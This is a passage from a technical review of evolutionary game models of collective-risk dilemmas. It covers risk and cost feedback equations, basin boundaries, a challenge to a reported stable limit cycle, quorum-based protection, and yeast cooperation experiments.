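Uncertainty also makes waiting more dangerous. When Abou Chakra and Traulsen made the target uncertain, the success rate in one setting fell from 95% to 80%, and to 50% with more uncertainty. *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change* (Abou Chakra, Bumann and colleagues, 2018) modelled losses that can occur repeatedly. Waiting worked only if players knew when they had to act and their contributions could effectively reduce the risk. In an experiment with an uncertain deadline, *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization* (2020) found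 that people gave more generously early on, but contributions became more unequal.

### Responding to the risk itself

People may also decide whether to contribute after finding out how high the risk is. Hua, Hui and Liu (2023), in *Evolution of conditional cooperation in collective-risk social dilemma with repeated group interactions*, study two types of player. Conditional players defect in the first two rounds and pay to observe their group, then contribute from the third round on if the group is short of its target and the risk is at least 0.5. Unconditional contributors always contribute. With groups of six and a target of three, unconditional contributors survived even at a risk of 0.25 if their starting share was high enough. At risks of 0.5 and above, this threshold for the starting share disappeared.

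At a risk of 0.25, the observers never switch, so they are defectors who pay a fee. The fee makes contributing relatively more attractive, so the result at this risk has little to do with conditional cooperation. The result at higher risks does come from switching, but it depends on leaving out people who never contribute. When Hua and colleagues added them, universal defection was stable again. In one case the population had three stable states, and most mixed starts led to a mixture of all three strategies.

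Zhou, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty* that most models still fix the risk. In their model, it varies randomly between 0 and 1 from one game to the next. Adaptive players give up some of their payoff to learn its value and contribute only if it exceeds their tolerance. There is more cooperation than in a population of only unconditional contributors and defectors if this tolerance is low, but less if it is high, because the adaptive players then contribute in too few games. Without random switching between strategies, one strategy eventually takes over. Zhou and colleagues calculate each strategy's odds of doing so only for populations that start with equal numbers of all three, so their results don't show how much those odds depend on the initial mix.

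## Averting a shared disaster when behaviour changes the risk

In the levee game, the risk of a flood stays the same however many households contribute, but many real risks change with what people do. Vaccination makes influenza less likely to reach the unvaccinated, and unchecked emissions make extreme weather more likely. Liu and colleagues therefore let the risk change with the share of contributors. In their model, a population can start with too many contributors as well as too few.

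### The two equations

Let x be the share of contributors and r the risk. In the simpler version of the model, they change as follows:

ε dx/dt = x(1 − x) × [Γ(x)rb − c],

dr/dt = r(1 − r) × [u(1 − x) − x].

The equation for x is the replicator equation from the levee game. Γ(x) is the chance that one contribution is decisive, b is the endowment and c is the cost of contributing. In the equation for r, free-riders push the risk up at rate u and contributors push it down at rate 1. The factor r(1 − r) keeps the risk between 0 and 1. The smaller ε is, the faster people change their behaviour relative to how fast the risk changes.

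Liu and colleagues use the same numbers in their examples as the levee game, with groups of N = 6, a target of M = 3 contributors, and a cost of a tenth of the endowment (b = 1 and c = 0.1). They set ε to 0.1, which makes the two speeds similar. If contributing is useless, the ratio of contributors to free-riders shrinks at rate c/ε = 1. If nobody contributes, the odds of disaster grow at rate u.

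If a free-rider raises the risk u times as much as a contributor lowers it, the risk holds steady when the share of contributors is u/(1 + u). With u = 2, for example, two thirds of the population must contribute.

### Where the population can come to rest

The model has up to seven equilibria. Two of them depend on the shares at which contributing breaks even when disaster is certain. In the example, these shares are x₁ = 12% and x₂ = 74%.

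| Share of contributors | Risk | Stable? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never |
| 0 | 1 | always |
| 1 | 0 | never |
| 1 | 1 | never |
| x₁ | 1 | never |
| x₂ | 1 | if x₂ is less than u/(1 + u) |
| u/(1 + u) | c divided by bΓ(u/(1 + u)) | if u is greater than (M − 1)/(N − M) |

The state with no contributors and certain disaster is always stable because the target requires more than one contributor. If 1% of the population contributes, the chance that a given contribution is decisive is about 0.1%. Contributing then saves a thousandth of the endowment on average and costs a tenth of it, so contributors die out even though everyone is about to lose their whole endowment. Because almost everyone free-rides, the risk stays at its maximum. Near this state, the share of contributors shrinks at a rate of c/ε and the remaining gap between the risk and 1 shrinks at a rate of u. Both rates are positive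 for any cost and any u. Wang and colleagues find that the corresponding state is always stable when the cost also changes.

The last equilibrium in the table is a mixture of contributors and free-riders at an intermediate risk. Its stability depends on which side of the peak of Γ(x) it is on. The peak is at x = (M − 1)/(N − 1), or 40% in the example. Above 40%, an extra contributor makes everyone else's contribution less likely to be decisive, so a small surplus of contributors shrinks. Below 40%, an extra contributor makes contributing more worthwhile for others, so a small surplus grows, as in the stag hunt. The mixture is therefore stable if more than 40% of the population must contribute to hold the risk steady, which happens when u is greater than 2/3.

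Cooperation can last only if free-riding raises the risk quickly enough. When free-riding raises it slowly (small u), a few contributors are enough to stop the risk from rising. But when so few contribute, changes in their share reinforce themselves, so a small drop can grow until cooperation collapses.

### Why a low initial risk can be fatal

At u = 2, the population has two stable outcomes. In one, nobody contributes and disaster is certain. In the other, 67% contribute and the risk of disaster is 61%. In the two examples Liu and colleagues plot, a population that starts with 40% contributors and a 30% risk reaches the second outcome, while one that starts with 10% contributors and a 10% risk collapses to the first.

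The basin boundary is the curve of states that lead into the saddle at 12% contributors and a risk of 1. Liu and colleagues don't give a formula for it, but anyone can trace it numerically by starting next to the saddle and running the two equations backwards. It passes through these points:

| Initial risk | Share needed if the risk stays fixed | Share needed if the risk responds | Share above which the population collapses again |
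|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | no share is enough | 29% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 34% | 18% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 15% | 99.5% |

The feedback helps populations with few contributors only if the risk rises before the contributors disappear. For example, two populations could both start with 20% contributors, one at a risk of 0.3 and the other at 0.1.

When the risk starts at 0.3, contributors at first get a lower payoff than non-contributors, and their share of the population falls to about 17%. By then the risk has risen to 0.59, contributors get the higher payoff, and their share recovers.

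If the risk starts at 0.1, contributors initially disappear about twice as fast, and the risk has further to climb. By the time it reaches 0.5, only about 8% of the population still contributes. At that share, contributing would not be worthwhile even if disaster were certain, so the rising risk comes too late.

The collapse that Liu and colleagues plot illustrates this less clearly. At u = 2, the boundary never drops below 12% contributors, so a population that starts with 10% collapses whatever the initial risk.

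### Too many contributors

The last column of the table is less intuitive. Suppose 97% of the population contributes and the risk is 0.1. Nearly every group meets its target with contributors to spare, so hardly any contribution is decisive, and people stop contributing. The risk keeps falling while more than two thirds of the population contributes, and is only about 0.02 by the time the share drops to that level. It then starts to rise, but from such a low level that contributors are nearly gone before it is high enough to matter.

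If the population had started with 80% contributors instead, the risk would have had less time to fall and the population would have reached the stable mixture. If the initial risk is below about 0.03, the population can't reach that mixture from any starting share of contributors.

This result depends on people responding only to current payoffs. A population that remembered the last disaster, or could foresee the next one, might keep contributing while the risk was low. Each group in the model also faces its own disaster, but the risk is common to all groups, so a contribution affects both the group's progress towards its target and the risk that everybody faces. The contributor's payoff includes only the effect on the target, so nobody contributes in order to lower the risk.

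### How fast people respond

The speed of the feedback, ε, doesn't affect which outcomes are stable, because it doesn't appear in any of the conditions in the table of equilibria. It does affect the basin boundary, so the report by Liu and colleagues that feedback speed makes no qualitative difference holds only for the stable outcomes.

Suppose a population starts with 25% contributors and a risk of 0.3, again with u = 2. At ε = 0.1, it reaches the mixture. If people change their behaviour ten times as fast (ε = 0.01), it collapses, because the risk barely moves before they react. The population then behaves almost as if the risk were fixed at 0.3, where it would need to start with 34% contributors to reach the mixture. If people respond very slowly instead, the risk rises almost to 1 before the share of contributors changes much, and starting with a little over 12% is enough.

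Liu and colleagues tested four values of ε, from 0.1 to 5, but always started with 40% contributors and a risk of 0.3. At u = 2, this starting point is well inside the basin of the mixture for all four values, so their test could not show the boundary moving.

### When the risk rises faster or slower

Changing u gives other outcomes. For populations that avoid collapse, the long-run results are as follows:

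| u | Contributors | Risk | Groups that meet the target | Share of the endowment people keep on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.32 | 66% | 84% |
| 2 | 67% | 0.61 | 90% | 87% |
| 4 | 74% | 1 | 95% | 88% |

At u = 4, it would take 80% contributors to hold the risk steady, but once 74% contribute, contributing is no longer worthwhile, even when disaster is certain. The risk therefore rises to 1 and stays there, as it does whenever u is greater than about 2.78. People still keep slightly more than they do at lower values of u, because the danger motivates enough of them to protect most groups. Whether a population reaches this outcome depends on where it starts. Liu and colleagues show that one starting with 40% contributors and a risk of 0.3 does, while one starting with 10% and a risk of 0.1 collapses.

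Liu and colleagues classify the merged equilibrium as unstable at the single value of u where the intermediate mixture meets the one where disaster is certain. But their calculation shows the risk moving away from 1 only if it starts above 1, which is impossible for a probability. If the risk starts below 1, it moves towards 1, so the equilibrium attracts nearby populations.

At u = 0.5, only a third of the population has to contribute to hold the risk steady. This is below the 40% peak, so the mixture is unstable. A population that starts near it swings more and more widely until it loses its contributors. Every path that Liu and colleagues plot ends in collapse. Inside the square of possible states, the only starting points that avoid collapse are the equilibrium itself and those on a single curve that leads to the saddle at 12%, and a real population could not stay on either.

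If the cost is more than about 35% of the endowment, contributing is not worthwhile at any level of risk, and collapse is the only stable outcome for every u.

### A risk that responds sharply

A risk may hardly change over a wide range of behaviour and then change quickly. Liu and colleagues mention extreme weather and sudden outbreaks of disease. Their alternative equation for the risk is

dr/dt = r(1 − r) × [1/(1 + e^(β(x − T))) − 1/(1 + e^(−β(x − T)))].

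The risk rises when the share of contributors is below a threshold T and falls when it is above. β determines how sharply the direction changes at T. At β = 0, behaviour has no effect on the risk. As β grows, the bracketed term approaches a step function, equal to 1 below T and −1 above it.

The share that holds the risk steady is now T instead of u/(1 + u), and the conditions for stability are otherwise the same. With the usual numbers, these are the outcomes for four values of T:

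- At T = 0.2, contributors disappear, because the mixture is unstable.
- At T = 0.4, the mixture is exactly at the peak of Γ(x), and Liu and colleagues again report a cycle.
- At T = 0.5, the population either collapses or settles at 50% contributors and a risk of 0.32.
- At T = 0.8, it either collapses or settles at 74% contributors and a risk of 1.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the existence of feedback matters more than its form. That's a fair reading for the list of stable outcomes, but the boundary depends on how quickly the risk changes at every share along the way, so a start that avoids collapse under one rule may not avoid it under the other. They don't fit either equation to data. They illustrate the two shapes with the COVID-19 epidemic in India, where the death rate among infected people fell roughly in a straight line for a few months and followed a curve over a longer period,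 but this example doesn't test the model.

### Is there a stable limit cycle?

Liu and colleagues report a special case at u = 2/3, where a population either collapses or approaches a stable limit cycle.

Liu and colleagues use a Hopf bifurcation in their argument, in which an equilibrium surrounded by spiralling paths switches from attracting to repelling them. A small closed orbit often appears near the switch. This orbit is stable, meaning that it attracts nearby paths, if a number called the first Lyapunov coefficient is negative, and unstable if it is positive. They calculated the coefficient numerically and got −1.4 × 10⁻⁸.

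There are two reasons for doubt. Even if the coefficient were negative, the stable cycle would appear for values of u slightly below 2/3, where the equilibrium repels nearby populations. At exactly 2/3, they would slowly spiral into the equilibrium. The coefficient is also so small that it looks like the rounding error left when a computer subtracts two equal numbers.

One can check the coefficient by hand. Once the risk is rescaled so that tiny orbits around the equilibrium become circles, the standard formula adds two terms, one from third derivatives of the equations and one from products of second derivatives. With the numbers of Liu and colleagues, these terms are −25/6 and +25/6, so the coefficient is exactly zero and gives no evidence of a stable cycle.

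A zero coefficient does not show what happens further from the equilibrium, but Dulac's criterion can. The version in *Smooth transformations and ruling out closed orbits in planar systems* (2023) multiplies both equations by a function of the state. If the divergence of the resulting vector field has the same sign throughout a region without holes, the region contains no closed orbit. *Limit Cycles Analysis and Control of Evolutionary Game Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (2022) applies the criterion to games with a changing environment, and *Resonant Amplification of Demographic Noise in Stochastic Common-Pool Resource Dynamics* (2026) uses it to rule out cycles in a model of a shared resource.

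The divergence measures whether a small patch of states expands or shrinks as the populations in it move. Multiplying both equations by the same positive function changes how fast populations move along their paths, but not the paths themselves. The divergence of the new equations measures how a patch's weighted area changes, with the function giving the weight at each point. No path can cross a closed orbit, so the weighted area inside it stays constant. A closed orbit therefore can't exist if the weighted area of every patch inside it would shrink, or if it would expand for every patch.

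### The test, step by step

The following calculation is not a published result, but it needs only ordinary calculus to check. Let V = (1 − r)/r, the odds against disaster, and multiply both equations by

B = V^q / [Γ(x) x(1 − x) r(1 − r)], where q = c(N − 1)/(ε(1 + u)).

B is positive wherever x and r are strictly between 0 and 1. The divergence is the derivative of B × dx/dt with respect to x plus the derivative of B × dr/dt with respect to r. Two facts make it simple:

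- The derivative of Γ(x), divided by Γ(x), is [(M − 1) − (N − 1)x] / [x(1 − x)].
- The derivative of V^q with respect to r is −qV^q / [r(1 − r)].

With these, the divergence becomes

B × {(c/ε)[(M − 1) − (N − 1)x] − q[u − (1 + u)x]}.

The chosen value of q makes the terms with x in the braces cancel. What remains is

B × (c/ε) × [(M − 1) − u(N − M)] / (1 + u).

This is a constant times B, which is always positive. The product is negative if u is greater than (M − 1)/(N − M) and positive if u is smaller, and in both cases no closed orbit can exist. With groups of six and a target of three, lasting cycles are therefore impossible unless u is exactly 2/3.

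At u = 2/3 the divergence is zero, so the weighted area of every patch stays constant. A stable limit cycle would attract nearby populations and shrink the weighted area of the band they occupy towards zero, so there can't be one here either. The closed orbits that exist are neutral cycles, as in zero-sum rock-paper-scissors.

### The exact boundary at u = 2/3

Like the product of the three shares in rock-paper-scissors, a conserved quantity determines the orbits. With ε = 0.1 and the other usual numbers, q is 3 and the quantity is

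H = V³/(3Γ(x)) − 10[V²/2 − V + ln(1 + V)].

To check that H never changes, first work out how its two ingredients move:

dV/dt = −V(2 − 5x)/3,

d(1/Γ)/dt = −(2 − 5x)(10r − 1/Γ).

Substituting these into the rate of change of H gives

dH/dt = [V³(2 − 5x)/3] × [−1/Γ − 10r + 1/Γ + 10/(1 + V)].

Since 1/(1 + V) is the same as r, everything in the last bracket cancels.

The basin boundary leads into the saddle at 12% contributors, where r = 1 and therefore V = 0. H is zero there, so it is zero along the whole boundary. A population cycles if H is negative, which means that

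1/Γ(x) < 30[V²/2 − V + ln(1 + V)] / V³.

If the left side is larger, the population collapses. The condition gives these ranges:

| Initial risk | Starting shares that lead to a cycle |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | none |
| 0.3 | 25% to 56% |
| 0.5 | 18% to 66% |
| 0.7 | 15% to 70% |

The lowest initial risk that allows a cycle is about 0.22, and it requires a start very close to 40% contributors. The boundary of the cycling region is a curve below the line r = 1, running from the saddle on that line with 74% contributors to the one with 12%. Populations between this curve and the line cycle around the equilibrium at 40% contributors and a risk of 0.29.

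Liu and colleagues plot two starts at this value of u, both with 40% contributors, at risks of 0.3 and 0.5. They describe the plots as showing that a population can either cycle or collapse. For both starts, 1/Γ(x) is 2.89. The right side of the condition is 3.76 at a risk of 0.3 and 5.79 at a risk of 0.5, so both populations should cycle forever, on different orbits:

| Initial risk | Range of contributors | Range of the risk |
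|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 38% to 42% | 0.28 to 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 24% to 58% | 0.23 to 0.50 |

Of these two populations, the one that starts at the higher risk always has swings about ten times as wide as the other's. A stable limit cycle would have drawn both into the same swings.

Numerical error may explain why a simulation would show a collapse. One of the plots for this value of u runs to a time of 100,000, or thousands of rounds, and small errors in each step can gradually move a simulated population from one neutral cycle to another. The orbit from a risk of 0.5 also passes close to the boundary. Its lowest risk is 0.229, where the arch is at 0.223, so a small outward drift would be enough to carry the simulation into the basin of collapse.

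The share of contributors averages 40% on both orbits, so averages would hide the difference between them, as they do in rock-paper-scissors.

Liu and colleagues remark that small oscillations are better for the system than large ones, because higher risk makes people more likely to lose their endowments. If the cycles are neutral, a one-off push towards the equilibrium would make the oscillations permanently smaller.

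The range of initial shares that lead to a cycle also depends on how fast people respond. At an initial risk of 0.3, this range widens from 25–56% to about 15–70% when people respond a tenth as fast (ε = 1).

### Close to the critical value

No real population would have u at exactly 2/3, but someone who watched a population close to that value for only a few rounds could easily mistake its swings for a lasting cycle. At u = 0.7, small swings around the equilibrium shrink by about 29% each round. At u = 0.65, they grow by about 20% each round, and the population eventually collapses.

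A fall in u below its critical value of 2/3 is more dangerous than a switch from steady cooperation to a stable limit cycle would be. Such a cycle would keep contributors in the population, but the divergence test rules one out just below 2/3. When the initial risk is 0.5 and u is slightly above 2/3, nearly half of all possible starting shares lead to lasting cooperation. When u is slightly below 2/3, none do, apart from exceptional states that no real population could maintain.

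### What remains open

One of the two reviewers for *eLife*, which published the article, wrote that Liu and colleagues had proved that a stable limit cycle can occur. The editors didn't question this result in the revisions they requested, and the journal's page of figures for the article has no correction notice.

The calculation does not settle the version in which the risk responds sharply. There, the bracket in the equation for the risk is curved rather than linear in x, so no choice of q makes all the terms with x cancel. Liu and colleagues again found a tiny negative coefficient at T = 0.4, −1.9 × 10⁻⁸. A hand calculation again gives exactly zero, because the curve has zero curvature at x = T and its slope drops out of the formula. The reported coefficient therefore doesn't show that the cycle is stable. It would take higher-order terms or a different argument to decide whether populations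 near that equilibrium spiral inwards, spiral outwards or keep their own orbits.

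## Shared disaster with a changing cost or a separate protective role

In the model of Liu and colleagues, a contribution always costs a tenth of the endowment. In practice, the cost often depends on how many others contribute. For example, when many countries cut their emissions, they develop the technology together and each pays less. Hua, Xu and colleagues (2024) model how cooperation and its cost influence each other in *Coevolutionary dynamics of collective cooperation and dilemma strength in a collective-risk game*. Wang and colleagues combine that feedback with the one between cooperation and risk, and find that a population can have three stable outcomes instead of two.

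### A third equation

The state now consists of the share of contributors x, the risk r and the cost c:

dx/dt = x(1 − x) × [Γ(x)rb − c],

dr/dt = r(1 − r) × [μ₁(1 − x) − μ₂x],

dc/dt = (α − c)(c − β) × [θ₁(1 − x) − θ₂x + θ₃r − θ₄(1 − r)].

The first two equations work as before. In the third, α is the highest cost and β the lowest, and the factors in front of the bracket keep the cost between them. Free-riders and a high risk raise the cost, while contributors and a low risk lower it. μ and θ set the strength of each effect. In the examples, groups of eight need five contributors, the endowment is 2, and the cost lies between 0.1 and 0.3.

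The worst state has no contributors, a risk of 1 and the highest cost, and it is stable for all values of these parameters. Near it, contributors die out and the risk rises to 1, as they do when only the risk responds to behaviour. The gap between the cost and its maximum also shrinks, at rate (α − β)(θ₁ + θ₃), which is always positive.

In every stable outcome that Wang and colleagues find, the cost is at its minimum or its maximum. An equilibrium with an intermediate cost can exist, but it is always unstable. If the cost rises slightly above that level, people contribute less, which raises the risk, and both changes push the cost up further.

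### Two outcomes, then three

In one bistable example (μ₁ = 0.7, μ₂ = 0.3, θ₁ = θ₂ = 0.5, θ₃ = 0.2 and θ₄ = 0.6), a population either reaches the worst state or settles at 70% contributors, a risk of 0.22 and the minimum cost. Suppose two populations start with 35% contributors and a risk of 0.6, where a contribution saves 0.17 on average. If the cost starts at 0.12, contributing is worthwhile immediately and the population reaches the cooperative outcome. If it starts at 0.28, the share of contributors falls too fast for the rising risk to reverse the decline, and the population reaches the worst state.

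Raising μ₁ to 2.5 and θ₃ to 0.3 makes the system tristable, meaning that it has three stable outcomes under the same parameters:

| Start: contributors, risk, cost | Long-run contributors | Long-run risk | Long-run cost | Groups that meet the target | Share of the endowment people keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 0.5, any cost | 0% | 1 | 0.3 | 0% | 0% |
| 70%, 0.5, 0.28 | 77% | 1 | 0.3 | 91% | 80% |
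| 70%, 0.5, 0.12 | 86% | 1 | 0.1 | 98% | 94% |

The first population collapses because contributing is never worthwhile when fewer than about 24% contribute, even at the highest risk and the lowest cost. The other two sustain cooperation, but the cost of contributing is three times as high in one as in the other. When the risk is 1, the cost falls only if more than 80% of the population contributes, and that many people contribute only if the cost is below about 0.23. A cooperating population therefore stays at whichever cost level it has reached, high or low.

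Such outcomes can differ in risk even when the same share of the population contributes. In another tristable example, 75% of the population contributes in both cooperative outcomes, but the risk is 0.29 in one and 0.87 in the other. Contributing costs three times as much in the second outcome. Because a contribution is equally likely to be decisive in both, the risk must also be three times as high to keep people contributing.

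### Is a more demanding target better?

Wang and colleagues find that a higher target shrinks the cooperative basin but raises the share of contributors, and slightly raises the success rate, for populations inside it. These are the results when the risk is 1 and the cost is at its maximum:

| Contributors needed out of eight | Starting share needed | Share at the stable mixture | Groups that meet the target | Share of the endowment people keep |
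|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 23% | 64% | 89% | 79% |
| 5 | 36% | 77% | 91% | 80% |
| 6 | 49% | 89% | 95% | 81% |

The levee game had the same trade-off, because a higher target moves the peak of Γ(x) and the break-even shares on either side of it towards more contributors.

Wang and colleagues conclude that a higher target can promote successful collective action. That is true for a population that is already cooperating, but the benefit is small. Raising the target from four contributors to six lets people keep only two percentage points more of their endowment and more than doubles the share of contributors needed at the start. For a population whose starting share is uncertain, the lower target looks much safer. In *Adaptive governance in collective risk social dilemmas*, Xu, Hua and colleagues (2026) argue that a static target can be unrealistic and study a repeated game in which governance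 adjusts during play.

### Would a temporary subsidy be enough?

Because the outcome depends on the starting cost, Wang and colleagues suggest that even a temporary subsidy might move a population to a cooperative outcome. They offer this as a policy implication and did not simulate it, but it can be tested with their equations.

In the bistable example, a population that starts with 35% contributors, a risk of 0.6 and a cost of 0.28 collapses without help. Suppose a government pays 0.16 toward each contribution, leaving contributors to pay about 0.12, while the underlying cost keeps following its own equation. If the subsidy lasts two units of time, the population reaches about 40% contributors and a risk of 0.75, then continues to the cooperative outcome unaided. If the subsidy lasts only one unit, the population collapses after it ends.

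A subsidy does much less for a population that is already close to the worst state. At a risk of 1 and a cost of 0.3, the population needs 36% contributors to sustain itself. A subsidy that cuts contributors' cost to 0.1 makes their share grow if it starts above 24%. A population with 30% contributors needs about two units of support, and one with 25% needs about eight. At 20%, a subsidy of this size fails however long it lasts.

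Even if contributions were free, a population starting with 10% contributors would take more than 60 units of time to reach 36%, because so few contributions are decisive. Without a subsidy, the number of contributors would halve every two or three units. To rescue such a population quickly, the government would have to pay people more than their contribution costs. So the suggestion is sound for populations near the basin boundary, but lowering the cost within the model's range cannot move a population out of the worst state.

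The conclusions also depend on how Wang and colleagues assume the three quantities affect one another. In a variant where a higher cost of contributing reduces the risk, the only stable outcome can be a population with no contributors, the highest cost and no risk. That is hard to interpret, since nobody bears the cost that supposedly keeps the risk down.

### Protectors who need a quorum

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection*, separate contributing from reducing the risk, which have been the same act so far. Their example is a network of countries that watches for epidemics. It costs extra to run, works only if enough countries take part, and protects even those that don't.

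In the main example, people form random groups of five. Ordinary cooperators each pay 1 into a pool, which is multiplied by 2.3 and shared equally among all five members. Each contribution returns 0.46 to the person who made it. Defectors pay nothing and make a disaster more likely. Its probability is 75% with one defector in the group and 94% with two. A disaster costs every member 4.

Protectors contribute to the pool like ordinary cooperators and spend another 0.4 on protection. If a group has at least two protectors, the probability of disaster falls by a fraction ω, the effectiveness of protection, for everyone in the group, including defectors.

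Without protectors, the game resembles the stag hunt. If more than 54% of the population cooperates at the start, cooperators take over and everyone earns 1.3. Otherwise defectors take over and everyone loses almost 4.

### Why better protection doesn't help rare protectors

A single protector in a group with four defectors pays 1.4 and gets 0.46 back from the pool. By not defecting, the protector also lowers the probability of disaster from 99.9% to 99.6%, which is worth about 0.01. The protector therefore earns 0.93 less than a defector would in a group of five defectors. The effectiveness ω does not affect this difference, because one protector cannot meet the quorum.

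If protectors are 1% of the population, a protector shares its group with another protector only about 4% of the time. Even perfect protection would then save a protector at most 0.16 on average, far less than the 0.93 it would have to make up.

This is entirely due to the quorum. If one protector were enough to activate protection, protectors would spread among defectors from any starting share once effectiveness exceeded about 23%. With a quorum of two or more, if rare protectors cannot spread in an all-defector population, making protection more effective will not change that. Li and colleagues therefore distinguish between how well protection works once it is active and whether a few protectors can establish it. In their epidemic example, better monitoring technology makes an existing network more valuable but does little for the first country to consider building one.

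### How a stable mixture appears

Suppose the population contains only defectors and protectors. As with contributing to the levee, the advantage of protecting is largest when protectors make up an intermediate share of the population, because one more is then most likely to be decisive. When protectors are common, there are also fewer defectors to cause a disaster.

Plotted against the share of protectors, this advantage forms a curve with a hump in the middle. Greater effectiveness raises the hump but leaves the left end at −0.93. At an effectiveness of 0.5254, the top of the hump touches zero, at a protector share of 27%. Above that effectiveness, the curve crosses zero on both sides of the hump. The crossing at the lower share of protectors is a saddle, and the one at the higher share is a stable mixture of defectors and protectors. This is a saddle-node bifurcation, in which a saddle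 and a second equilibrium appear together as a parameter passes a critical value.

| Effectiveness | Starting share of protectors needed among defectors | Protectors at the stable mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12% | 45% |
| 0.9 | 8.5% | 50% |
| 1 | 7% | 51% |

Greater effectiveness lowers the starting share needed, but never to zero. Perfect protection still fails in a population with 5% protectors and 95% defectors.

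Ordinary cooperators can't invade the mixture. At an effectiveness of 0.9, they would earn 0.48 less than the others, because protection has already removed most of the danger that their restraint would reduce. People in the mixture lose about 0.6 on average, compared with a loss of almost 4 when everyone defects and a gain of 1.3 when everyone cooperates.

A larger quorum makes the mixture harder to sustain. Li and colleagues find that the minimum effectiveness needed rises from 0.53 with a quorum of two to 0.66 with three and 0.83 with four. A worse disaster does not always make the mixture easier to sustain. When the loss is 6 instead of 4, they find that the mixture is stable at an effectiveness of about 0.32 and above 0.59, but not in between.

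### A map of 45,451 starting mixes

Universal cooperation and universal defection are both stable at any effectiveness, so the new mixture makes the system tristable. Li and colleagues found the three basins at an effectiveness of 0.9 by following the replicator equation from 45,451 evenly spaced starting mixes. Every mix led to one of the three outcomes except the population made up entirely of protectors, which is an unstable equilibrium and so does not change. Halving the time step or running the calculation for longer did not change the outcome from any starting mix.

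The map shows that the mixture attracts a whole region of starting points, but this region does not reach the all-defector corner. Populations with too many defectors still end in universal defection, although protection would work very well if they could activate it. Solving the equations from three fairly similar mixes gives three different outcomes:

| Ordinary cooperators | Defectors | Protectors | Long-run outcome |
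|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 50% | 5% | everyone defects |
| 40% | 50% | 10% | half defectors, half protectors |
| 50% | 40% | 10% | everyone is an ordinary cooperator |

In the third population, protectors spread at first, while there are enough defectors to make protection worthwhile. As defectors disappear, protection loses its value. Ordinary cooperators keep the extra 0.4 that protectors give up, so they replace the protectors, and the most successful outcome has no protectors left.

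### A finite population with rich and poor countries

Wang and colleagues and Li and colleagues both assume an infinite population whose members meet at random. Neither group fitted its parameters to data, so figures such as 24% contributors or 8.5% protectors illustrate how a threshold arises and are not estimates for any real population. The assumption of random meetings matters especially for the quorum, because protectors who lived near each other could reach it locally while still being rare overall. Li and colleagues warn, however, that clustering could also leave some regions protected and others permanently unprotected.

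In *Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality*, Pacheco and Santos (2024) model a population of 200 countries, 40 rich and 160 poor, which form groups of six. The risk falls as more groups meet their target. Countries tend to copy others that do better and occasionally choose a strategy at random.

This population spends most of its time around one state, in which about 83% of rich countries and 78% of poor ones contribute and the risk is low. The starting mix has no lasting effect. Conditions favour escape from a bad start because random choices keep producing new contributors, and one rich and one poor contributor are enough for a group to meet its target. But as in the stag hunt, the time it takes to reach this state from universal defection could matter more than the long-run result.

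The result also depends on whom countries copy. If rich countries copy only rich ones and poor countries only poor ones, most rich countries still contribute but only about 25% of poor ones do. When Pacheco and Santos made 10% of the poor countries, 16 in all, contribute unconditionally, the number of poor contributors rose from about 40 to about 135, so those 16 led roughly 80 others to contribute.

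## Yeast populations: a basin boundary measured in the laboratory

The basin boundaries in the disaster games come from equations with illustrative numbers. With yeast, researchers can start dozens of real populations on both sides of a boundary and follow each one for many generations. Sanchez and Gore (2013) did this with two strains of baker's yeast in *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*. Mixed populations either settled at a stable mixture of the two strains or died out, depending on their initial density and the initial proportions of the strains.

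### Sharing sugar

The yeast grew on sucrose, or table sugar. To use it, the cells need an enzyme that splits it into two simpler sugars, glucose and fructose. Cooperators make this enzyme and keep it just outside the cell membrane, so about 99% of these sugars drift away to other cells. Cheaters lack the gene for the enzyme. They live on sugar that cooperators release, and they use no resources to make the enzyme.

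When cooperators are dense, the liquid contains plenty of simple sugar and both strains grow fast, but cheaters grow slightly faster because making the enzyme slows cooperators' growth. When cooperators are sparse, both strains grow slowly, but cooperators have the advantage because they keep about 1% of the sugar they make.

In *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*, Allen and Nowak (2013) describe a loop in which a shortage of cooperators makes the population less dense, which favours cooperators. As they recover, sugar becomes plentiful and the population grows. Cheaters then spread faster than cooperators until sugar runs short again.

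The state therefore has to include both the density of cells and the share of cooperators. Sanchez and Gore first followed four mixed cultures and plotted each quantity against time, and both seemed to change erratically. When they plotted density against the share of cooperators instead, the same data formed orderly spirals.

### Sixty cultures

For the main experiment, Sanchez and Gore started 60 cultures with different densities and different shares of cooperators. They grew each culture for 23.5 hours in 0.2 millilitres of liquid, then diluted it 667-fold with fresh liquid and let it grow again. To maintain its density, a population had to double more than nine times a day. The two strains glowed in different colours, so a machine could count them separately. The experiment lasted five days, or about 50 generations.

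Populations on one side of a boundary spiralled towards a mixture with about 57,800 cells per microlitre, 8.6% of them cooperators, while those on the other side died out. The paths of another 60 cultures, which started near this mixture and ran for eight days, also spiralled.

Sanchez and Gore had predicted this pattern with a simple model. *Feedback between population and evolutionary dynamics* (2013), the preprint of their article, gives the model's boundary. With 667-fold dilution, a population needs roughly 440 cooperators per microlitre at the end of a day's growth. That means a total density of about 880 cells per microlitre if half the cells are cooperators, and about 4,400 if only 10% are. The rule becomes less accurate in crowded cultures, where the strains compete for the remaining food.

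The cultures clearly show that a boundary exists, but it could lie anywhere between neighboring starting points that led to different outcomes. Sanchez and Gore also note that their measurements were noisier at the low densities on the extinction side.

### Why cooperators gain ground in a dying population

In the populations that died out, the share of cooperators rose. This seems odd, since the populations were dying for lack of cooperators.

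*Dynamics of a producer-parasite ecosystem on the brink of collapse* (Chen, Sanchez and colleagues, 2013) gives growth rates for the same two strains that explain this result. After each dilution, cells take about three hours to start growing, which leaves 20.5 hours for growth. While there are fewer than 276 cooperators per microlitre, cooperators grow at 0.31 per hour and cheaters grow 7.5% more slowly. At these rates, cooperators multiply about 575-fold in a day and cheaters about 357-fold.

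Neither strain grows enough to offset the 667-fold dilution. Cooperator density falls by about 14% a day and cheater density by about 46%. Cooperators make up a growing share of the population only because cheaters decline faster.

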